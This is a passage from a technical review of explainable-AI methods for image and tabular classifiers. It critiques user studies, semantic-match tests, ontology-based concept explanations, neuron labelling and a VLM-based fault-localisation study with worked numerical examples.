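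The paper presents that rejection as a result about wrong labels, but it is weak evidence about the experiment with birds and dogs, where 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. With entirely random labels, most predictions are wrong, as they are with the reset layer and the unfamiliar breeds, and participants relied on those predictions to reject the network.

The shortcut is a better test of the maps, because the pictures had the same backgrounds as in training and most predictions were presumably right. Most participants said the map for the network with the shortcut did not highlight the part of the image they expected. That network's mean rating was lower than the sound network's by 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with integrated gradients.

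The study's conclusion that people rely mainly on predictions therefore fits three of the four defects. The maps may have helped with the fourth, the shortcut, but the study had no group that saw predictions without maps. Participants could also have become suspicious just from seeing photograph after photograph of Chihuahuas against the sky.

The medians give a rough idea of the error rates if we count a rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection. With integrated gradients, the median rating for the shortcut was 3, so at least half the ratings missed the defect. With the other two methods, the median was 2, so at most half missed it, which could still be no more reliable than a coin toss.

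### Two hundred participants, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues included the missing control group in their 2022 study of hospital tags, stripes and blur. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training examples, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports a statistically significant effect.

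| | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Defective, not warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw only predictions couldn't identify the defective network. They gave both networks a median rating of 4 without a warning, but rated the defective network higher than the sound one when they had a warning.

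Among people who got no warning, the median rating for the defective network was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one. This is some evidence that explanations help, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. The median for the sound network was also 3 among people who saw influential examples, so these examples seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

The only median below 3 came from people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that only this group rejected the defective network. But the TCAV medians for the sound and the defective network differ by one point with or without the warning, so the warning seems to have made people stricter about both networks rather than better at telling them apart. The medians for SmoothGrad also differ by one point in both groups. A median on a five-point scale is coarse,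 though, and could hide a real improvement.

TCAV may have an advantage because each score comes with the name of a concept. Someone who sees a high score for "stripes" doesn't have to work out what a bright patch represents.

The results may not apply to specialists. Adebayo and colleagues describe the study as a test of explanations used by practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 were very familiar with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none.

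### How practitioners check explanations

Specialists seem to have trouble judging explanations too. Of the 43 people who answered the survey in *Position*, 34 had used methods that explain a finished model, and the other nine had used only models that people can read directly. Among the 34, 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. When asked why they picked their method, 52.9 per cent cited easy implementation or good documentation, and 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research.

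Of the 34 respondents, 44.1 per cent said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a challenge, slightly more than in the full sample. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the paper acknowledges that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 29 to 61 per cent.

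Survey respondents also reported how they had evaluated the correctness of their explanations, and could choose several answers. Of these respondents, 35.3 per cent had used a quantitative measure and 44.1 per cent had compared the explanations with expert knowledge. In total, 23.5 per cent either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. This figure combines the 14.7 per cent who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations and the 8.8 per cent who weren't sure.

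About three-quarters of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. This is weak evidence that the explanations were correct, because an explanation that agrees with what an expert already believes will feel helpful whether or not it reflects what the model computes.

### Where the model looks and what it recognises

A heatmap for a picture of a dog may highlight the head. The map shows only where the important pixels are, and the reader interprets them as a head. The network might be responding to the shape of the head, the texture of the fur or the colour of the collar, which are all in the same place.

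In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) argue that this is the main problem with attribution in medicine. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the heatmaps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical. Both highlight a dog's snout and paw, so the husky heatmap looks reasonable only when seen alone.

The flute example has two possible explanations. The same pixels may affect both class scores, or the attribution method may ignore the class, as one version of LRP did for a cat and a spaniel. The example alone doesn't show which is right, but either way, someone who saw only the first map would be overconfident.

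*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. Several maps highlight fat in the liver. The doctor knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and assumes the model recognises it too. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and neglect evidence against it. The survey respondents who trusted explanations that met their expectations ran the same risk.

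Both papers propose *semantic match* as the remedy. An explanation has semantic match if its meaning is clearly defined and it can be translated unambiguously into human terms with the same, or nearly the same, meaning. In the doctor's case, the model would have to produce such maps when, and only when, the liver is fatty.

A heatmap without such a definition still has a mathematical meaning, given by its formula, even if nobody can name what a pixel belongs to. Cinà and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it a matrix of values "without rhyme or reason". The clustering software that revealed the padding around the aeroplanes also worked without any description of what the maps depicted. But the heatmap lacks a connection to the doctor's concepts, which the doctor needs to draw a medical conclusion.

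### The test, worked on a dog's tail

Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog, and an inspector thinks that the map highlights the tail. Cinà and colleagues turn this reading into a hypothesis, θ, and ask two questions:

- Do all cases with a similar map satisfy the hypothesis?
- Do all cases that satisfy the hypothesis have a similar map?

To answer them, the inspector needs a collection of pictures, a measure *d* of the distance between two maps and a limit ε below which two maps count as similar. If $e_c$ is the map that prompted the hypothesis and $M(f,x,y)$ is the map for picture *x*, the test compares two sets:

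$$X^{\varepsilon} = \{x : d(M(f,x,y),\, e_c) \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad X^{\theta} = \{x : (x,y) \text{ satisfies } \theta\}$$

The match is perfect if the sets are identical. Otherwise, Cinà and colleagues measure the overlap with two proportions:

$$q_1 = P(x \in X^{\theta} \mid x \in X^{\varepsilon}), \qquad q_2 = P(x \in X^{\varepsilon} \mid x \in X^{\theta})$$

These are the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts a tail whenever the map is similar to the original one. Suppose the inspector has 1,000 animal pictures and gets these counts:

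| | Similar map | Different map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail visible | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No tail visible | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The precision is 120/150, or 80 per cent, and the recall is 120/200, or 60 per cent. An inspector who took every similar map to mean a tail would be wrong about 30 of the 150 maps and would miss 80 of the 200 tails.

Both figures depend on ε, and any choice of it is somewhat arbitrary. Cinà and colleagues therefore also rank the pictures by distance and calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a random picture with a tail has a map closer to the original than a random picture without one. If two pictures with tails have distances of 1 and 4, and two without have distances of 3 and 6, the picture with a tail is closer in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

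The AUC depends only on the order of the distances. Multiplying every distance by 100 would not change it, even though none of the maps would then be much like the original. For hypotheses about a model's general behaviour, Cinà and colleagues add the median distance from the original map. They also recommend repeating the calculation with other starting pictures, because a different $e_c$ can give a different result.

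The test is an improvement on looking at maps and nodding, because it can prove the inspector wrong. It has two weaknesses, however.

The result can depend on which distance the test uses. Suppose the original map gives a score of 1 to the 100 pixels of a dog's tail in one corner, and 0 to all others. If another dog's tail is in the opposite corner and gets the same scores, the Euclidean distance between the two maps is √200, or about 14. A blank map is only √100, or 10, from the original, so the test would treat it as the better match. For objects that can appear anywhere, the inspector needs a distance that allows for differences in position, such as one measured after aligning the animals.

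The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that different hypotheses about a map's meaning can select the same pictures. Dogs photographed from the side usually show a tail, and dogs facing the camera usually don't. If this were true of every picture in the collection, "the map means a tail" and "the map means a dog seen from the side" would get the same precision, recall and AUC. The network might also be using something else visible from the side, such as the legs. To separate the hypotheses, the inspector would have to erase the tail from some pictures and see whether the output changes. This is the same test used for a suspected watermark, and it doesn't require a map.

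### A learned interaction that fails the test

Cinà and colleagues also describe an experiment on artificial data with a known answer. The data has two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a binary feature $x_3$. The outcome depends on whether this score is high enough:

$$x_1x_3 - (1 - x_3)x_1 + x_2$$

A higher $x_1$ raises the score when $x_3$ is 1 and lowers it when $x_3$ is 0. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the outcome and explained its predictions with SHAP. They picked a case with a negative $x_1$ and $x_3 = 0$ in which both features had positive SHAP values. They hypothesized that the model had learned that $x_3 = 0$ reverses the effect of $x_1$, and tested this by checking whether other cases with a negative $x_1$ and $x_3 = 0$ had similar explanations.

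We can work out what a perfect model would do in this test. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have means of zero, $x_3$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the three features are independent. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_3$ changes the expected score alone, so the Shapley formula divides their joint effect equally. With $x_2 = 0$, four typical cases look like this:

| $x_1$ | $x_3$ | Score | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_3$ |
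|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first two rows have the same explanation, but only the first satisfies the hypothesis. Every case with a negative $x_1$ and $x_3 = 0$ has a mirror image with a positive $x_1$ and $x_3 = 1$, and their Shapley values are identical. So, apart from sampling error, no choice of ε can raise the precision above 50 per cent.

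The AUC can still reach about 0.83 because only a third of the cases that don't satisfy the hypothesis are mirror images. These are closer to the original than the cases that do satisfy it half the time, but the other two-thirds could all be farther away. An inspector might consider 0.83 a reasonable match even though half the similar explanations belong to the wrong cases.

The low precision correctly shows that the explanation means only that $x_1$ and $x_3$ together raised the output, not that "$x_1$ is negative and $x_3$ is 0". Cinà and colleagues describe the result of their test as the extent to which a model's explanations confirm or reject a hypothesis about its behaviour. This model has learned the reversal perfectly, so here the explanations would give poor support to a true hypothesis. Running the model on the four cases in the table would show that the hypothesis is true.

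### Are tables exempt?

Cinà and colleagues argue that critics of attribution have generalised from a problem specific to data such as images. They distinguish low-level features, which are the individual entries of the input, from high-level features, which are patterns in groups of entries. In an image, one pixel's colour means nothing by itself, and only a pattern, such as a kidney-shaped group of pixels, has meaning. But in a patient's record, a systolic blood pressure of 180 has meaning by itself. If a risk model gives that entry the highest score, any trained user knows which quantity the score refers to.

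They recognise that the distinction isn't absolute. Tables contain high-level features too, such as a combination of two laboratory values that indicates a stage of kidney damage. Text is in between, because some words are clear alone and others depend on their context. A match also depends on the user, since an abbreviation that an intensive-care doctor understands may mean nothing to a patient.

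Researchers can also turn an image into a table by measuring named properties, as they did before neural networks could process raw pixels. For example, a pathologist understands a score for the average size of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample. This works only if someone knows in advance what to measure.

The argument about tables is correct but incomplete, because suppressor variables show that a clear column name isn't enough. In Haufe and colleagues' example with two features, the classifier gives the noise feature $x_2$ a weight of −0.62, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give it a score of −0.62$x_2$. The hypothesis that a score of at least 0.62 means $x_2$ is −1 or lower is true in every case, so its precision and recall are both 100 per cent, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the target.

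The same goes for age in the earlier blood pressure example. The doctor knows what age is, but mistakenly takes a high score for age to mean that age is linked to the disease.

Cinà and colleagues concede most of this. They say that a match concerns only what the importance refers to, not how the method calculates it or whether it is sensible. In their view, the match lets a clinician engage with the explanation and disagree with it. For example, a clinician might discount a high score for blood pressure after recognising that medication caused the reading.

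This kind of oversight is valuable when the clinician knows something that isn't captured in the model, but with a suppressor such as age, it can lead the clinician to reject a sound model. An attribution score in a table therefore needs a shared meaning for both the feature and the number. The column heading identifies the feature, but to understand the number, the clinician would have to know that it describes the model's formula and not the disease.

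People can have trouble even when the model is linear and the features are familiar. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with linear models of house prices. Participants could see the coefficients but still found it hard to identify the models' mistakes.

### What readers add to an explanation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, approach the problem from psychology. People tend to understand machines by analogy with people, and they do this even with simple moving shapes. When they explain someone's behaviour, they draw on a few everyday ideas, which Jacovi and colleagues call folk concepts:

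- A representation cause is something in the world that affects how the actor sees the situation.
- The internal representation is how the actor sees it.
- An external cause affects the outcome without affecting the actor's view.
- A contrast case is an alternative situation in which things would have gone differently.

They illustrate these ideas with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera is a representation cause, because it makes the software misread a speed limit of 20 km/h as 50. The misread limit is the internal representation. A bump in the road is an external cause, because it throws the car off course without the software ever detecting it. In one contrast case, the camera is clean and the car drives at 20 km/h.

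Feature attribution supplies the representation cause but often not the contrast case. In one example, a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the model treats the word as a nationality and compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may think the model treats it as a type of food and compare the review with "Best fish I've ever had!" The highlighting is compatible with both readings, but the two readers would expect the model to behave differently on other reviews.

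For images, a baseline such as a black picture can serve as the contrast case, but only if the reader knows which baseline the method used.

This account covers more than semantic match does. A table column with a clear name would meet Cinà and colleagues' requirement, but its attribution score would still lack a contrast case and an explanation of how the model uses the value. On this view, the doctor who sees a high score for age has filled in what is missing with an incorrect medical theory.

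Jacovi and colleagues instead call an explanation successful if it leaves a person with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. The explanation doesn't have to be correct. They regard faithfulness as useful but not necessary, because an explanation that people can read probably can't be completely faithful, and people accept explanations from each other without proof. How long to search for contradictions depends on the situation, and a person who finds one can revise the mental model and continue.

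That standard may suit everyday use, but an inspector needs to know how hard someone has searched for contradictions. Checking a mental model's predictions on randomly chosen inputs makes coherence a test with a known error rate. Suppose the inspector writes down predictions for 30 such inputs, and the system behaves as predicted every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of contradictions could still be almost 10 per cent.

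Attribution maps may not help people much in predicting a model's output. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, cited in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. Someone who thought the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by their shape would have predicted its output correctly for most pictures in the collection, because the pictures with the watermark also contained horses. The edited pictures of the horse and the sports car are better test cases, because someone who thought the classifier relied on the watermark would predict different outputs for them.

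## Linking explanations to domain ontologies

When a doctor looks at a heatmap and thinks of fatty liver, the concept comes from the doctor. Several research groups have tried to have software supply such concepts by linking a model's inputs, training examples or hidden units to an ontology. The software can then use concepts such as "road" or "body of water" and the relations the ontology records between them.

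Most of these methods compare groups of inputs instead of using attribution scores, and their results depend heavily on how people labeled those inputs.

### Five lines of description logic

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, use a small university as their example of an ontology. Here are five of its statements, with simplified names:

$$\begin{aligned}
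&\text{Researcher} \sqsubseteq \text{Person} \sqcap \exists\text{holds.PhD}\\
&\text{Professor} \sqsubseteq \text{Researcher} \sqcap \exists\text{holds.TenuredPosition}\\
&\text{Researcher}(\text{Bob})\\
&\text{Professor}(\text{Mike})\\
&\text{supervisedBy}(\text{Bob}, \text{Mike})
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃holds.PhD describes anyone who holds at least one PhD. The first two lines are general rules, and the other three are facts about individuals. A program can infer from these lines that Mike has a PhD, although nobody entered that fact.

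A *class expression* combines concepts and relations into a description. For example, ∃supervisedBy.Professor describes anyone with at least one professor as a supervisor, and it fits Bob. Expressions can also use ⊔ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ∀ for "only". The program would not conclude that ∀supervisedBy.Professor fits Bob, because he might have an unrecorded second supervisor who is not a professor. Description logics treat a missing fact as unknown, not as false. This open-world assumption causes problems with photographs, because lists of the objects in them are rarely complete.

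The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the standard format for such statements on the web. It is based on description logics, which leave out parts of ordinary predicate logic so that a program can always reach an answer. The university example needs only a very small description logic called EL, which is popular for biomedical ontologies because reasoning in it stays fast.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi distinguish three roles for ontologies in explanation:

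- In reference modelling, an ontology gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing AI systems and their explanations. The Explanation Ontology is one example.
- In common-sense reasoning, it adds background knowledge that the user needs to understand an explanation.
- In knowledge refinement and complexity management, it adjusts the level of detail, for instance by replacing "professor" with "researcher" for a reader who doesn't need the distinction.

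The second and third roles could help with verification by turning a list of pixels or objects into a statement that someone can test.

### From image regions to concepts

The first step is to connect the input to the ontology. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, did this for ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. The procedure has three steps:

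1. List the objects that people recorded in each photograph.
2. Match each name to a class in the ontology. The researchers used SUMO, a general-purpose ontology with about 25,000 terms, and added a class where they found no match.
3. Enter the photograph and its objects as individuals, and link them with the relation "contains".

This records which objects are in the photograph but not which of them affected a model's output. An attribution map could add that information if someone has outlined the objects. Ghidini, Perotti and Schifanella (2019), in *Quantitative and Ontology-Based Comparison of Explanations for Image Classification*, measure how well a map fits an outline with

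$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{\text{inside}} m_i - \sum_{\text{outside}} m_i}{\sum |m_i|} + 1\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the score of pixel *i*. If no score is negative, this is simply the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline. A map with 70 per cent of its attribution on a ladybird gets ½(0.7 − 0.3 + 1) = 0.7.

On the one ladybird picture tested, LIME and Grad-CAM matched the outline best, while LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient did better on deletion tests. A map can therefore match a person's idea of the object without being the best guide to the model. The concept "ladybird" also comes from the person who drew and named the outline, not from the map.

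### A search on six photographs

Once the photographs are linked to an ontology, software can search for a class expression that fits one group and not another. Sarker and colleagues tried this with three outdoor and three indoor warehouses. They used the dataset's own labels and assumed that a trained network had produced them. These are the recorded objects:

| Photograph | Objects |
|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
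| Outdoor 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| Outdoor 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

A program called DL-Learner looks for expressions that fit all the positive examples, here the outdoor photographs, and none of the negative ones. It prefers short expressions and settles for an approximate one if it finds no perfect fit. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, score such expressions by their *coverage*:

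$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit} + \text{negatives that do not fit}}{\text{all examples}}$$

For the warehouses, some candidates would score as follows:

| Expression | Outdoor photographs that fit | Indoor photographs that do not fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.Box | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| ∃contains.Tree | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| ∃contains.Door | 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| ∃contains.Road | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
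| ∀contains.¬Floor | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

DL-Learner returned ten solutions. Five use recorded objects: a window, a road, a building, no floor and no ceiling. Only the other five needed the ontology, because they use more general classes from SUMO, such as "transitway", which includes roads.

Two of the solutions have weaknesses that their scores don't reflect. The expression ∀contains.¬Floor means that the photograph contains no floor. Under the open-world assumption, no list of objects can establish this, so the search has to treat every unlisted object as absent. The other solution is that the photograph contains a "self-connected object", which SUMO defines as an object that doesn't consist of disconnected parts. Shelves and floors seem to qualify, so this expression can exclude the indoor warehouses only if the ontology doesn't classify shelves and floors as self-connected objects.

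A perfect score also means little with six photographs. There are 20 ways to choose three of them as the positive examples. In two of the 20, the real grouping and its reverse, the presence or absence of a single object perfectly separates the positive examples from the others. A random grouping would therefore score perfectly 10 per cent of the time, and allowing longer or more general expressions can raise that figure but not lower it.

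The ten solutions describe only the photographs, since no network was involved. If a real network's predictions defined the two groups, the search would describe which photographs the network treats differently. All ten solutions would still fit equally well, however, and the network might use any of them or none.

Attribution could supply the groups. For example, an inspector could take the horse images whose maps highlight the bottom left corner as positive examples and the other horse images as negative ones. The resulting expression would be a hypothesis, which the inspector could check with the test for semantic match. But the search could find the watermark only if somebody had recorded it as an object.

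### Concepts from selected training examples

Lécué and Wu (2018), in *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, explain a single prediction with concepts drawn from the training data. Their method works like this:

1. Select training examples close to the input, and others that represent the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Do this for the predicted class and for the alternative.
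2. Look up each feature's value in a large knowledge graph, and match the result to a concept in the domain ontology.
3. Look for more general concepts that cover at least two of the concepts found.
4. Remove from the predicted class's list whatever the alternative's list already covers.
5. Rank the remaining concepts.

One example uses records of 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer between 1958 and 1970. The features are the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of affected lymph nodes. For a 30-year-old who had surgery in 1964 and had one affected node, the model predicts survival for at least five years. The highest-ranked explanation is that the patient belongs to the Silent Generation, born between 1925 and 1941, while the contrasting examples belong mostly to the earlier G.I. Generation.

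This is easy to read, but the model has no feature for generations. Someone born in 1926 would have been 32 at an operation in 1958 and 44 at one in 1970. The model could give these two cases different predictions, even though the same generation concept covers both. The explanation also leaves out the lymph nodes on the survival side, because "no affected nodes" appeared in both groups. A concept that appears in both groups can be dropped even if it is much more common in one of them.

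The selection of examples is also questionable. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, Lécué and Wu use the outermost training points to represent the decision boundary. If the survivors were aged 30 to 50 and the other patients 60 to 80, the 30-year-old would count as a boundary case, even though the prediction would change at around 55.

The first step is probably the most useful part for verification. The nearby training examples could show that the data contains few patients like the one in question, which would help an inspector judge whether there is enough data. The inspector can see this from the ages and dates, and translating them into generations would only make it harder to notice.

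### Labels for hidden neurons

Dalal and colleagues applied the search to the hidden units of a network. They trained ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene in ADE20K, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets, and studied a late layer with 64 neurons. Their ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation.
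2. Take the photographs that reach at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation as positive examples, and those at or below 20 per cent as negative ones.
3. Search for a class expression that separates the two groups, and use the best one as the neuron's label.
4. Search Google Images for the label, and feed 80 per cent of the resulting pictures to the network. Count the label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these activate the neuron.
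5. Use the remaining pictures for a statistical test.

The fourth and fifth steps are a strength because a label can fail them. Neuron 1, for example, was labelled "cross walk", and the label was confirmed because 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89 per cent) activated the neuron. In the final test, 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures (91 per cent) activated it, compared with 29 per cent of the pictures for other labels.

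The statistical test was Mann–Whitney, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those for the label's own pictures tend to rank higher. It doesn't require the activations to follow a normal distribution. For neuron 1, the p-value was below 0.00001.

Dalal and colleagues compared their method with two others. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to choose from 20,000 common English words. The other method used GPT-4 to identify, from the object lists, what set the positive examples apart.

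| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that passed the statistical test | Different labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology search | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues report 19, 12 and 5 different labels, but their detailed results give the numbers in the last column. One of GPT-4's two failures may also be a misprint, since the published test statistic of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not 0.164. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the ontology search did best. It produced the greatest variety of labels, but GPT-4 labelled more neurons successfully. However, many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom" and "bedroom", repeat the classes the network was trained to recognise, so they reveal less.

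The statistical test is easier to pass than it looks. With the usual correction for running 20 tests at once, 17 of the ontology labels would pass instead of 19. A neuron can also have a tiny p-value without being a reliable detector. If 50 in 1,000 pictures showed a crosswalk, neuron 1 would activate for about 46 of them and about 275 of the other 950, so only about one in seven of the pictures that activated it would show a crosswalk. The neuron labelled "central reservation" passed too, although 85 per cent of the pictures for other labels activated it.

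The coverage scores are even less informative. All 50 neurons that ever activated got a label with a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 of these labels were confirmed. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new pictures activated its neuron. The scores are probably this high because few photographs activate a neuron strongly. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that fits nothing has a coverage of 0.99. Averaging the success rates for the positive and negative examples would give it 0.5.

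Neuron labels give some information about what a network computes internally, so they are most relevant to model structure. They might also expose a shortcut, for instance if a neuron in a horse classifier responded to watermarks. But they don't show how a neuron affects the output, and the method doesn't involve feature attribution. The labels depend on the people who annotated ADE20K, and the confirmation depends on Google's search results. The ontology provides the vocabulary and the more general terms. Most of the confirmed labels name ordinary objects, so a search over the annotations alone might have found many of them, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

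### Label distances and heatmaps

An ontology can also measure how serious a mistake is. Confusing a tabby cat with a Siamese cat is a smaller error than confusing it with a bus. WordNet, a large database of English words, arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and one common measure of similarity between two of them is

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the closest shared ancestor}}{\text{depth of } a + \text{depth of } b}$$

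Suppose tabby cats, Siamese cats and buses are all at depth 10, the two cats share an ancestor at depth 9, and cats and buses share one at depth 3. The similarity is 0.9 between the two cats and 0.3 between a cat and a bus.

Ghidini and colleagues used this measure to compare six attribution methods on about 1,000 pictures of tabby cats. They masked each picture's pixels in the order of their attribution scores and recorded how far the predicted label drifted from "tabby cat". A good map should make the label drift early, which gives a small area under the curve of similarity. They reported how skewed these areas were for each method, on the view that a high positive skewness indicates mostly small areas:

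| Method | Skewness |
|---|---|
| LRP | 1.032 |
| Gradient | 0.909 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.887 |
| RISE | 0.882 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 |
| LIME | 0.590 |

They conclude that methods with access to the network's internals find the important pixels better than those that only query it. But skewness is a poor basis for a ranking because it doesn't depend on the average. For example, areas of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same skewness as areas of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. They say the averages also support their conclusion, but they don't list those averages. Contrary to their conclusion, RISE, which only queries the model, scores higher than Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients.

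The experiment evaluates attribution methods, not a model's structure, data or training. It also has the weaknesses of other deletion tests. Guided Backpropagation scores nearly as well as the gradient here, although its maps hardly change when someone resets a network's upper layers.

A later study with one of the same researchers used a taxonomy during training. In Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, the starting point is that ordinary training treats all wrong answers alike, so "shark" is no worse than "teaspoon" for a picture of a spoon. They worked with CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and an extended version of its taxonomy. They replaced the usual label with a mixture:

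$$\text{new label} = \beta \times \text{usual label} + (1 - \beta) \times \text{similarity to each class}$$

The similarity counts the taxonomy levels at which two classes fall into the same group. Maple and oak, for example, differ only at the lowest of five levels. With β = 0.4, the error rate was 22.7 per cent, about the same as the 22.5 per cent for ordinary training, but the average distance in the taxonomy between the predicted and true classes fell from 2.36 to 2.22. The correct class was missing from the top five predictions more often, in 7.4 per cent of cases instead of 6.2.

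Perotti and colleagues then examined the problem of the husky and the flute, where unrelated classes have nearly identical heatmaps. Ideally, they argue, two heatmaps should be as similar as the classes they explain. They compared the map for each picture's true class with the maps for the other classes and calculated 48 million distances:

$$10{,}000 \text{ pictures} \times 100 \text{ classes} \times 4 \text{ models} \times 3 \text{ attribution methods} \times 4 \text{ distance measures}$$

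Adding semantic information reportedly improved the relative similarity of the heatmaps. The evidence is weaker than the 48 million distances make it look, because they all come from the same 10,000 pictures and four kinds of model.

The labels themselves may also explain the result. The new labels train the network to raise the score for "oak" whenever it raises the score for "maple". If the oak score were always 0.9 times the maple score, the two gradient maps would differ only in brightness, whether the network recognised leaves or just a green background. Similar maps for related classes are therefore not evidence that the network has learned what the classes have in common. An engineer can check whether training on the taxonomy had the intended effect by looking at the mistakes on held-out pictures, which requires the taxonomy and the true labels but no heatmaps.

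### Concepts from a vision-language model

Annotating every picture is expensive, and a vision-language model may make it unnecessary. One such model, CLIP, represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so software can measure how well a picture matches the word "wheels". *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP in this way to look for faults in a ResNet18 image classifier with ten classes, including trucks, ships and frogs.

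They divided the classifier into an *encoder*, which turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, and a *head*, the last layer, which turns those numbers into a class. They then fitted a linear map from the encoder's numbers to CLIP's. The map helps locate the fault when the classifier gets a picture wrong but CLIP gets it right. If CLIP also picks the right class from the mapped numbers, the encoder has preserved the necessary information and the fault is probably in the head; otherwise, it is probably in the encoder.

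The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test pictures wrong, and CLIP got 145 of these right. To check whether the method blames the correct part, Hu and colleagues planted faults by randomising some of the weights:

| Location of the planted fault | Errors blamed on the encoder | Errors blamed on the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

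The method correctly traced 91 per cent of the errors caused by faults throughout the encoder and 98 per cent of those caused by faults in the head, but only 28 per cent of those caused by a fault in the single block. In that last case, an inspector who followed the majority of the method's diagnoses would have replaced the head and left the faulty block in place.

Of these studies, only this one planted faults in a network and counted how often its method located them, and it comes closest to checking whether training went right. The check uses neither an ontology nor feature attribution. It also works without concepts such as "wheels", using only CLIP and the names of the ten classes. Comparing the network with a saved copy would be a simpler and more reliable way to detect randomised weights, but it wouldn't help with a fault acquired during training.

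Hu and colleagues use concepts to try to explain the errors. They compare 18 concepts in pairs, for example by testing whether a picture matches "metallic" better than "ears", and display the results in a grid. They call the grid a semantic heatmap, although it contains no attribution scores. A person has to list the concepts relevant to each class.

For trucks, the grids suggested that the encoder had trouble with wheels and text, but this is based on only eight misclassified trucks. The largest differences from the correctly classified trucks were between 0.25 and 0.45, and a difference of 0.25 amounts to two of the eight pictures.

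They also used the grids to flag wrong predictions while the classifier was running, but the study leaves the error rates of this check unclear. Its introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80 per cent, while its results table lists 16 per cent as the total share of wrong predictions detected. The results for individual classes range from 50 to 100 per cent, so the 16 per cent total can't summarise the same test. Each class had only about four wrong predictions to detect on average, and for horses the method also flagged 92 per cent of the correct predictions.

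### Mapping errors and missing concepts

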